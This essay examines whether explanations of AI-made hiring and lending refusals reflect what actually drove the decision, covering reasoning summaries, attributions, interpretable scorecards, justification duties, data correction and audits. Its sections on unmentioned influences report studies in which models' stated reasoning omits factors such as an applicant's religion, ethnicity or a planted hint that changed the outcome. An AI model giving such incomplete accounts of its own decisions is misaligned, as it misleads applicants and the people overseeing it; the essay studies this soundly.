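Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning to deployers, but the Claude 4 models return a summary instead, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Anthropic says it summarizes the reasoning to prevent misuse. All three providers can return an encrypted version of the reasoning, which the deployer can't read but can store and send back to continue a conversation.

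An employer that wants the full text of a model's reasoning can run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on its own computers. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how to process the reasoning from its open-weight models.

The providers send all of this to the deployer, not to the affected person. If an employer stores a readable summary about an applicant, the summary would probably count as the applicant's personal data under the GDPR, as a credit score does. The applicant could then ask for a copy. An employer that keeps the current models' default settings will have no summary to provide.

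### Why attributions fit text badly

A feature attribution divides a single number among a fixed list of factors. An employer that gives a language model a two-page CV starts with no such number or list. It first has to decide whether the factors are words, sentences or whole sections, and what to put in place of the ones it removes. When SHAP replaces an applicant's income with the average, the result usually still describes someone who could exist, but deleting "not" from "I have not completed the training" makes the CV claim the opposite.

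Attribution is also harder when the output is a paragraph rather than a single number. Researchers can calculate attributions for each output token and then combine them, but this requires care when the text is long. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) warns that parts of the output that barely depend on the input can distort the total once the software rescales the contributions. For instance, contributions of 0.002 and 0.001 become shares of 67 and 33 per cent, just as contributions of 2 and 1 would. This distortion happened very rarely in practice, and a simple check catches it.

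*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) looks for the input sentences that most influenced a sentence in the output. The method tests its selection by changing the input and measuring how far the new text still supports the original sentence. But a language model can write plausible text from memory, so removing an influential sentence may have little visible effect. If an employer deleted the line about six years of nursing from a CV, the model might still write that the applicant "has experience with patients", because the rest of the CV suggests it. An attribution based on that test would make the nursing job look unimportant.

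The employer could instead ask the model for a mark out of ten and attribute that mark to individual sentences in the input. But the mark is coarse, so several sentences may each matter a little without any one of them changing a six to a seven.

### Stated reasons are more output

It is much easier to ask the model why it rejected someone. A language model produces text one token at a time, each based on the input and what it has already written. If it writes "reject" first, the reasons it writes afterwards are a continuation that fits the rejection and can't have caused it. They may match what influenced the output, but nothing in the process guarantees this.

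The reasoning a language model produces before its answer can influence that answer, and the model may need it for difficult tasks. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) points out that this reasoning may still not contain all the information the model used. The paper treats it as an output that people can monitor, not as a record of the computation.

Asking a model for reasons can also change its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites studies in which asking for an explanation made models' predictions less accurate. An employer that ranks applicants with one request and asks for reasons with another may therefore get an explanation that doesn't apply to the original ranking.

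This matters legally because the EU's Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" to the person's data. An employer that copies the model's stated reasons into a letter needs other evidence that those reasons describe that procedure. The most direct way to get it is to change the application and see how the model's output changes. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) defines faithfulness by comparing the concepts that an explanation implies were influential with those that actually were. It identifies the latter by having another language model rewrite the input with one concept changed.

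### Influences that the reasons leave out

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, credits Turpin and colleagues (2023) with showing in experiments that a model's written reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave misleading hints to 12 open-weight reasoning models and examined 10,506 cases in which the hint had influenced the answer. Because the models were open, it could compare their full reasoning with the visible answer. In 55.4 per cent of cases, only the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and in 11.8 per cent, neither the reasoning nor the answer did. Someone who read only the visible answer would therefore have missed the influence in about two thirds of cases.

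An applicant is in the first position, and so is a deployer that uses a commercial model with default settings. A deployer that requests a summary depends on the summarising model to keep the relevant sentence. The hints were planted, so the percentages don't apply directly to hiring or lending, where the misleading information would be in the application itself.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether language models' stated reasoning leaves out factors that influence their decisions. They had seven models decide whether to interview applicants for a software engineering job, approve loans and admit students, using 1,336 CVs, 2,500 artificial loan applications and 1,500 artificial student applications. Their software generated factors that might affect the decisions, such as religion or writing style, then produced two versions of each application that differed in that factor. A factor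 counted as an unmentioned influence if it shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount and appeared in the models' reasoning in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

Some of the influences they found in hiring and lending were:

| Decision | Version that did better | Model | Difference in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Female name or pronouns | Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8 to 5.1, depending on the wording |
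| Interview | More Spanish, which the job didn't require | QwQ-32B | 4.0 |
| Loan | More proficient English | Gemma 3 27B | 4.8 |
| Loan | More formal tone | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 |
| Loan | Minority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 |
| Loan | Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In its reasoning, the model cited the same debt-to-income ratio both times, treating it as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as a weakness outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. If a lender had given the debt ratio as the reason in a refusal letter, the applicant would have had no grounds to doubt it, because the figure was correct and lenders do care about debt.

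The findings on language and tone are perhaps the most useful to an applicant. Someone who writes informally can ask a friend to edit their next application, but only if they know their style counted against them.

These effects are small, and most decisions stayed the same. About a third of the detected influences had confidence intervals that included zero, so some may not be real. The rewritten applications may also have differed in more than the intended factor, although a quality check removed 42 per cent of the candidate factors for problems like this. When the researchers gave a model hidden biases, their method found 85 per cent of them, which suggests that it misses real influences more often than it reports false ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

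Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models. In loan decisions, it would note an applicant's background and call it irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues' method counts this as a mention, so it drops background from its list of unmentioned influences even if background changed the decision. An applicant who reads that their background was irrelevant therefore can't take this as proof that it had no effect.

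### When stated reasons help

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, present the best evidence in favour of stated reasons. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases, which is much the same as what an applicant wants from an explanation.

They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes-or-no questions such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to resign. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a second, real record that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. Mayne and colleagues measured the benefit as

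gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, explanations that raise accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30 per cent. Across 7,000 pairs of records, the gain ranged from 11 to 36.5 per cent depending on the model. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. *From Plausible to Actionable* says such explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection, but they can be useful for prediction whether or not they do.

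If an employer uses one company's model to rank applicants and another company's model to write the reasons for the rankings, those reasons may be less informative than if the ranking model had written them.

In 5.8 to 15.1 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

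In the income data, changing someone's education made a highly misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changing their sex, race or age made no difference. This need not conflict with Arcuschin and colleagues' results, because an influence that changes 3 to 5 decisions in 100 would hardly affect an average measure of how predictable a model is. Stated reasons can be a decent guide to the main factors and still leave out a small preference for one group. They are therefore more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to improve than to one who suspects discrimination.

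The benefit is uncertain even for the first applicant. Language models, not people, made the predictions, and none of the tasks involved a loan refusal. An applicant who receives a single explanation also can't tell whether it is one of the misleading ones.

### Supplying what was missing

Rejections often cite something the application lacks, such as a driving licence or management experience. These are the easiest reasons for an applicant to check. Rastogi used quiz questions to study how reliable such reasons are when small open-weight models give them. Each question came with short profiles of several possible answers. The model chose one answer, then named another it had ruled out and what was missing from that answer's profile.

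About 32 per cent of the specific complaints were plainly wrong, because the profile did contain the supposedly missing fact. Larger models reading CVs may make fewer such errors, but applicants can check for them by rereading their own applications. If a letter cites a missing licence that is listed on page one, the applicant has a clear ground for asking a person to look again.

Rastogi then tested the accurate complaints about missing facts by adding the fact and repeating the question. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B had ruled out a film because its profile didn't mention the director's death. After Rastogi added a sentence about the death, the model chose that film and cited the new sentence. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length didn't change the choice.

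In one of three set-ups, the relevant sentence clearly changed the choice more often than the irrelevant one. Among the questions where only one of the two sentences changed the choice, the relevant sentence did so about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant one. The other two set-ups showed no clear effect for the profile criticized in the model's explanation. The strongest result was unrelated to the stated reason. The same irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the criticized profile than when it went to one not mentioned in the explanation. So if an applicant adds the missing qualification and succeeds the second time, the qualification may not have made the difference.

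Token probabilities might not resolve the question. In the film example, the written answer switched to a new choice, but the probability of that choice, measured separately, rose only from 0.055 to 0.079.

An employer can run a better test than an applicant can, because it can submit the original application and an altered version to the same model on the same day. It should submit each version several times, since the answers vary. Suppose the model rejects the original in 12 of 20 runs and a version with a driving licence added in 3 of 20. The licence probably mattered. The applicant would also be interested to learn that the original succeeded in 8 of 20 runs, which means the rejection was partly chance. The applicant couldn't have learned this from the letter, because it described only one run.

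### Letters written from attributions

When a conventional model makes the decision, a language model can at least explain it from a table of attributions. *How good is my story?* (2024) reports that users found GPT-4's narratives accessible, which is an advantage because even legal experts struggled with a SHAP chart. The narratives also add context and reasoning from the language model's general knowledge, which can introduce claims that the attributions don't support.

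Suppose a language model explains the invented lender's earlier attributions of −40 for card use, −30 for credit history and −20 for income as follows: "The main reason was your card use of 60 per cent, which suggests that your household budget is under strain. Your two years of credit history also counted against you, although your income of 3,500 euros helped." This explanation contains two errors about income and one unsupported claim, even though it reads better than most refusal letters.

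*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes software that can catch the errors. Another language model extracts the rank, direction and value of each factor from the letter, and the software compares them with the original table:

| Factor | Attribution table | Letter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 60 per cent, lowers the score, first | 60 per cent, lowers the score, first | Correct |
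| Credit history | 2 years, lowers the score, second | 2 years, lowers the score, second | Correct |
| Income | 3,000 euros, lowers the score, third | 3,500 euros, raises the score, third | Wrong value and direction |

The software reports the mismatches to the model that wrote the letter, which then corrects them. This check seems a sensible minimum for any lender that sends such letters, but it depends on the second model reading the letter correctly, and it compares the letter only with the attributions. If the attributions describe the lender's model poorly, the corrected letter will repeat their mistakes.

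The comment about the household budget is harder to check because the table has no entry to compare it with. *How good is my story?* explores measures such as perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. But a comment can be highly predictable even if it played no part in the lender's formula. The applicant might respond that they had just paid for a funeral, and so argue against a reason the lender never used. A lender can avoid this by telling the language model to add no explanations of its own and having someone check that it added none.

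Language models may also reverse the direction of attributions that seem counterintuitive, and do so more for some social groups than for others, a possibility raised in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026). In the earlier German credit example, asking for a larger loan would have led to approval. A language model that reversed LIME's positive weight for the loan amount would produce a more believable letter but remove the applicant's best argument for a review.

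*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* also measures which factors the letters cover and how positive their wording is. Two equally accurate letters can differ in how encouraging they sound. An applicant sees only their own letter, so they can't tell whether the lender's software writes more discouraging letters to people like them, who might then be less likely to appeal or reapply.

### Answers to an applicant's questions

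A chatbot could fix one of the main weaknesses of a refusal letter by letting the applicant ask questions. The obvious question is what would have been enough for approval. But Arcuschin and colleagues cite 2025 research which found that language models can't reliably produce the smallest change that would alter an outcome, because they change too much or too little.

The lender would have approved the invented applicant's loan at 35 per cent card use. A chatbot could err in either direction and still sound like it was giving ordinary financial advice. If it answered "about 50 per cent", the applicant would reapply with a score of 530 and be refused again. If it answered "below 20 per cent", they would pay off far more debt than necessary.

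A lender can prevent this by letting the chatbot send changed records to the scoring formula, so that the chatbot only has to interpret the question and report the result. If a language model made the original decision, the chatbot could rerun that model with a changed application, though a dependable answer would take several runs. Applicants can't tell from the conversation which kind of chatbot they are using, so they should ask the lender to confirm in writing that the figure came from the model that produced the refusal.

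## What would serve affected people better than an after-the-fact explanation?

Letters, attributions and chatbots are all attempts to explain a model that the refused applicant cannot read or query. There are four proposed alternatives. The lender could use a model that anyone can read. It could be required to justify its decision to the applicant instead of describing the computation. It could show applicants their data, correct any errors and have a competent person review the decision. Or regulators and groups of applicants could examine thousands of decisions together.

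### Using a model that people can read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that organisations should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for somebody. This argument holds for explanations of a whole model, but an explanation of a single decision, such as "we would have approved you at 35 per cent card use", can be exactly true. Even then, the applicant has to trust the explanation software as well as the model, whereas an interpretable model needs no such software.

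Scorecards belong to a family called additive models, which have the form

g(p) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

Here p is the prediction, x₁ to xₘ are the facts about the person, β₀ is a starting score, and each function f turns one fact into points. If p is a probability, g converts it to log-odds. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) treats scorecards as a special case of linear models, which are a special case of additive models. The invented lender gives 40 points per thousand euros of income at every level. An additive model could let the points level off above 4,000 euros, and a drawn curve would replace the single number.

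Some additive models include terms for pairs of facts. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, gives the example of a model that predicts whether Titanic passengers survived. For one passenger, the model adds a starting value of −0.010 to three terms of 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. The total is −1.919 (the terms are rounded), which corresponds to about a 13 per cent chance of survival. The −2.012 is part of the calculation itself, not an estimate of it. Pair terms also avoid the awkward way Shapley values split a combined effect between two facts. When the invented lender took off 30 points for high card use combined with a short credit history, SHAP assigned 15 points to each. A model with pair terms would list one penalty of 30 and name both facts.

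An exact list of points doesn't determine which two reasons belong in a letter, because the choice depends on which comparison is used. But an applicant who has the whole points table can make any comparison they like and work out that 35 per cent card use would be enough.

### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful facts such as income and debt. US courts use COMPAS, a commercial score that requires more than 130 entries per person, in bail and parole decisions. On data from Broward County, Florida, three simple rules were about as accurate. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three.

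Recent tests on financial data are less favourable. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan records. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) used records of Taiwanese card customers and a survey from four East African countries, from which the models predicted who had a bank account. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) fitted an additive model alongside the opaque model it was explaining. All three report AUC, which for loans is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random customer who repaid.

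| Data | Readable model | Opaque models |
|---|---|---|
| 14 loan datasets (Baesens and colleagues) | Logistic regression: 0.715 | CatBoost: 0.750; TabPFN-3: 0.764 |
| Taiwanese card customers (Kanziga and colleagues) | Logistic regression: 0.719 | XGBoost: 0.775 |
| East African survey (Kanziga and colleagues) | Logistic regression: 0.854 | XGBoost: 0.873 |
| Data in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* | Additive model: 0.900 | Black box: 0.917 |

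Given 1,000 pairs of borrowers from the loan records, each with one who defaulted and one who didn't, logistic regression would rank the defaulter as riskier in 715 pairs. CatBoost, a program that builds gradient-boosted trees, would do so in 750. Lower accuracy hurts applicants too, because a lender that approves the same number of people using a less accurate ranking will generally refuse more of those who would have repaid.

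Readable models can do better than logistic regression, but Baesens and colleagues did not test additive models with curves. These seem to narrow the gap without closing it. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, includes the Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model that learns its curves from data. On average, the best method on each dataset had 14.4 per cent less error than the Explainable Boosting Machine, and 8.3 per cent less than LightGBM's boosted trees. By the rating formula in *TabPFN-3* (2026), LightGBM would beat the Explainable Boosting Machine on about four datasets in five. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports that additive models built from neural networks beat older additive models but often trail XGBoost.

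Results vary widely around these averages. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression nearly matched XGBoost on one dataset, scoring 0.701 against 0.716 out of a maximum of 1, but on another it scored only 0.476 against 0.942. A lender has to try both kinds of model to find out how large the gap is on its own data.

Opaque models are also getting better. Developers trained TabPFN-3, a tabular foundation model, in advance on huge numbers of artificial tables. It scores a new applicant by reading the lender's past cases, without further training. On the 98 classification datasets in *TabAbax* (2026), the best method had on average 31.0 per cent less error than the best linear entry and 20.6 per cent less than CatBoost, but only 9.7 per cent less than the leading foundation model. Tabular foundation models make a refusal harder to explain. Baesens and colleagues ask whether an attribution would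 reflect the lender's own customers or relationships the model had learned in advance.

However, part of Rudin's argument is that real projects, unlike benchmarks, don't hold the data fixed. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The significant gains came from interpreting the results, finding faults in the data and trying again.

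*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* argues for keeping the accurate model and explaining it. It turned the explanations into a predictor, which was only slightly less accurate than the black box. The explanations therefore captured most of the general pattern, but one person's letter could still give a wrong explanation. During development, the researchers found that the obvious way of reading LIME's output reversed every explanation. They caught the mistake and wrote a test for it, but not every lender would do so.

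Rudin suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. Based on the figures above, many lenders could show that their opaque model performs better, so the ban wouldn't affect them. It might achieve more to adopt a weaker suggestion and require organisations to report how accurate readable models are for the same task. The public could then judge whether the extra accuracy is worth the opacity, as long as lenders had to make a serious attempt at a readable model.

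### Readable models can be unfair, long or expensive

Anyone can see that the first of the three arrest rules treats a 19-year-old man differently from a woman of the same age with the same record. Rudin describes sex as an optional factor, so a court could leave it out. But a readable rule isn't necessarily fair, and someone has to object to it before that happens.

Even models designed to be readable can be hard to read. Koike objects that the curves in standard additive models are often too irregular for an expert to check against what they know. Restricting each pair term to one smooth hill or valley gave an AUC of 0.824 on diabetes data, only slightly below the 0.829 of a standard additive model. But the restricted model had 15 terms, which is a lot of diagrams for a loan applicant to interpret.

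*No silver bullet* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023) shows that decision trees and rule lists can give needlessly long reasons. A set of facts is sufficient if the decision would stay the same whatever the person's other facts were. In one example, a tree used five features but two were sufficient for the result, so someone reading down the branches might report conditions that made no difference. Software can find the shorter reason efficiently, so a lender could use a tree but shouldn't just send the applicant a picture of it. The invented scorecard doesn't have this problem, because changing any of its three facts far enough would reverse the refusal.

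Readable models can be harder to build and sell. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep the model small took significantly longer to train. Rudin writes that many organisations lack analysts with the right training, and that a supplier can hardly charge per prediction for a model made of three rules that fit on a card.

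Kanziga and colleagues try a compromise in which boosted trees correct a scorecard's output. The combined model matched XGBoost's accuracy on the Taiwanese data. But the scorecard supplied at least 90 per cent of the prediction for only about 6 per cent of people, so almost everyone would still need an explanation of the correction.

### Owing the person a justification

An applicant who has the lender's complete points table could still ask why card use should matter. Górski thinks the lender owes them an answer, and borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is how they defend it. Explanation software deals only with discovery. Górski argues that a credit applicant needs the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that leads from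 these to the decision.

Górski compares a bank that buys a credit score to a court that hears an expert witness. A Polish court is free to reject the expert's opinion, and even when it agrees, it can't simply state in its judgment that an expert has decided. Likewise, a bank shouldn't be able to justify a decision just by pointing to a score.

Górski argues that without a justification, the right to an explanation is a "regulatory fiction" in which the lender complies on paper but the applicant can't use what they receive. That fairly describes four unlabeled decimals, or a letter about a regularly tested score. But it doesn't seem to apply to a counterfactual that includes the recorded values, which can help someone find an error even if they never learn why card use matters.

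The invented lender might write: "Your use of 60 per cent of your card limit counted most. Among our past customers, those who used more than half of their limit missed payments more often, and your income did not make up for this." The applicant could dispute the figure, explain that they had just paid for a funeral, or ask for the evidence about past customers. Without that evidence, the lender would struggle to defend using the factor. A duty to justify decisions might push lenders towards models whose factors they can defend, though staff would need time to write and check the arguments.

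The justification risks becoming a rationalisation, a respectable argument that had nothing to do with the decision. Human judges may also decide by intuition and find their reasons afterwards. But, as Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue, a duty to give reasons influences a person who has yet to decide, not a model that has already produced its output.

According to Górski, US courts in the COMPAS litigation accepted that the score's workings could stay secret because the decision had a separate rationale. This reasoning is worrying because, if a separate rationale is enough, nobody has to examine what the score contributed.

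Górski suggests that language models could write justifications from the case data and the output of explanation software, with logical rules to guard against invented facts. Such rules could stop a letter from citing a factor that the lender's model doesn't use. They might not catch a true but irrelevant reason, like the debt ratio that Claude Sonnet 4 cited for opposite decisions on two nearly identical loan applications. A better check would be to apply the stated reason to other applicants. If a letter cites card use, but people with the same card use and otherwise weaker applications got loans, the letter has left something out.

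*Accountable Artificial Intelligence* argues that accountability differs from supplying information in that other people can question the reasoning. So a lender's justification is of limited use unless someone there reads the applicant's reply.

### Correcting the file and looking again

The hypothetical applicant can get the refusal overturned without understanding the formula if they can see that their card use was recorded as 60 per cent and prove that it is actually 30. The law already gives many people some right to see and correct their data.

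Errors are more likely in long files. Rudin supposes that staff mistype 1 entry in 100 and calculates that more than half of all COMPAS surveys would then contain a mistake. With 130 entries and independent errors, the share is 73 per cent. At the same error rate, a file with three entries would contain a mistake in 3 per cent of cases, and one with twelve in 11 per cent. Actual error rates may be quite different, but the affected person always has more to check in a longer file.

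Many corrections will not change the decision. If the invented lender's figure for card use is wrong by 5 percentage points, the score changes by 10 points, which matters only to people within 10 points of the threshold. The figure for the applicant was wrong by 30 percentage points, which lowered their score by 60 points, more than the 50 they lacked. Rudin's arithmetic suggests that mistakes are common in long files, but it doesn't show how many refusals a right to correction would reverse.

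A lender could also show applicants their recorded data before it decides. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues similarly describe due process as notice and an opportunity to be heard before an authority infringes someone's rights. The main drawbacks are delay and the work of checking applicants' evidence. Applicants would also mostly report errors that hurt them, so the remaining errors would tend to be in their favour.

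Sometimes the file is accurate but leaves out something important. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current charge is, and judges are supposed to allow for that themselves. Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. Similarly, a loan officer who hears about the funeral can't decide how much it should matter without knowing what the model has already counted. A competent reviewer therefore needs to know which facts the model used, and needs the time and authority to change the decision.

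Reviewers may also defer to the model. Górski cites the Dutch childcare benefits cases, in which public authorities followed the results of opaque risk assessments because "computer said so", and the assessments contributed to discrimination against families. Requiring reviewers to write their own reasons should help, since they can still change the decision.

The share of reviews that change the outcome is an ambiguous measure of success. If reviewers reverse 40 per cent of refusals, they may be thorough, or the original decisions may be poor. If they reverse 2 per cent, the model may be good, the reviewers may be deferring to it, or the people with the best cases may not have asked for a review. A lender could learn more by giving reviewers a random sample of files, including unchallenged refusals, without telling them what the model had decided.

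### Examining many decisions at once

A person with an accurate file can't tell from their own letter whether the lender treats people like them worse than others. Kanziga and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in their East African data. Rural people were 18 percentage points more likely than urban people to have more than 30 per cent of their prediction come from the opaque correction, and people with at most primary education were 32 points more likely than those with more schooling. Men and women hardly differed.

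If a lender used such a model, the people with the least education would most often get the decisions that are hardest to explain. But these models predicted bank account ownership, not loan repayment. Kanziga and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure tends to classify people as easier to explain when the scorecard gives them a high probability, so some of the gap may come from how they defined the measure.

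Even a simple difference in approval rates takes many cases to detect. Suppose a lender approves 60 per cent of one group and 56 per cent of another. An auditor would need about 2,400 decisions from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap with a standard statistical test. A large bank has that many, and a regulator can ask for them. The auditor would then have to compare people with similar finances, because a gap in approval rates doesn't prove discrimination.

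Regulators can also inspect the model, since the AI Act gives market surveillance authorities a way to obtain a system's source code, as Górski notes. In group claims, members can split the cost of an expert and agree to share their data. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the court's expert wanted CK to see scores the company had given other people. A consumer group could collect such scores from its members more easily than one customer could get them from strangers.

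Collective scrutiny has drawbacks too. Auditors may need sensitive data that lenders don't hold, such as people's ethnicity, and regulators need skilled staff. A finding may come years after the refusal. Under the CFPB's current reading of US credit law, a practice's unequal effect on different groups is not enough for a claim. A lender with excellent overall statistics can still refuse someone because it has confused them with a debtor of the same name.

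### Combining the proposals

The proposals answer different versions of the question "why was I refused?".

| Proposal | What did the model compute? | Were the data and the rule right? | What can I do next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | Answers exactly | Shows the rule but doesn't defend it | Lets the person calculate what would be enough |
| Justification | Doesn't answer | Defends the rule | Gives the person an argument to dispute |
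| Correction and human review | Doesn't answer | Tests the data, and the rule's fit to this person | Gives the person somewhere to send evidence |
| Regulators, auditors and group claims | Doesn't answer for one person | Tests the rule across many people | Offers little until a finding leads to compensation or a new decision |

A readable model makes justifications safer because the applicant can check whether the lender used the factor it is defending. A fluent justification for an opaque model is the riskiest combination, since neither the applicant nor the letter's writer may know whether the justification is true. Correction and outside audits become more important if a lender needs an opaque model for accuracy.

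Human review can make decisions less consistent. If reviewers make exceptions for people who write persuasive letters, they may disadvantage those who don't, so auditors should examine the reviewers' decisions as well as the model's. Publishing a scorecard also has a drawback, because it makes the scorecard easier to copy or game.

Corrections can help people other than the applicant. If many of them trace to one data supplier, a regulator knows to investigate that supplier. A lender that uses a readable model can also fix the data and refit the model, as the engineers in New York did, and may recover some of the accuracy it gave up.
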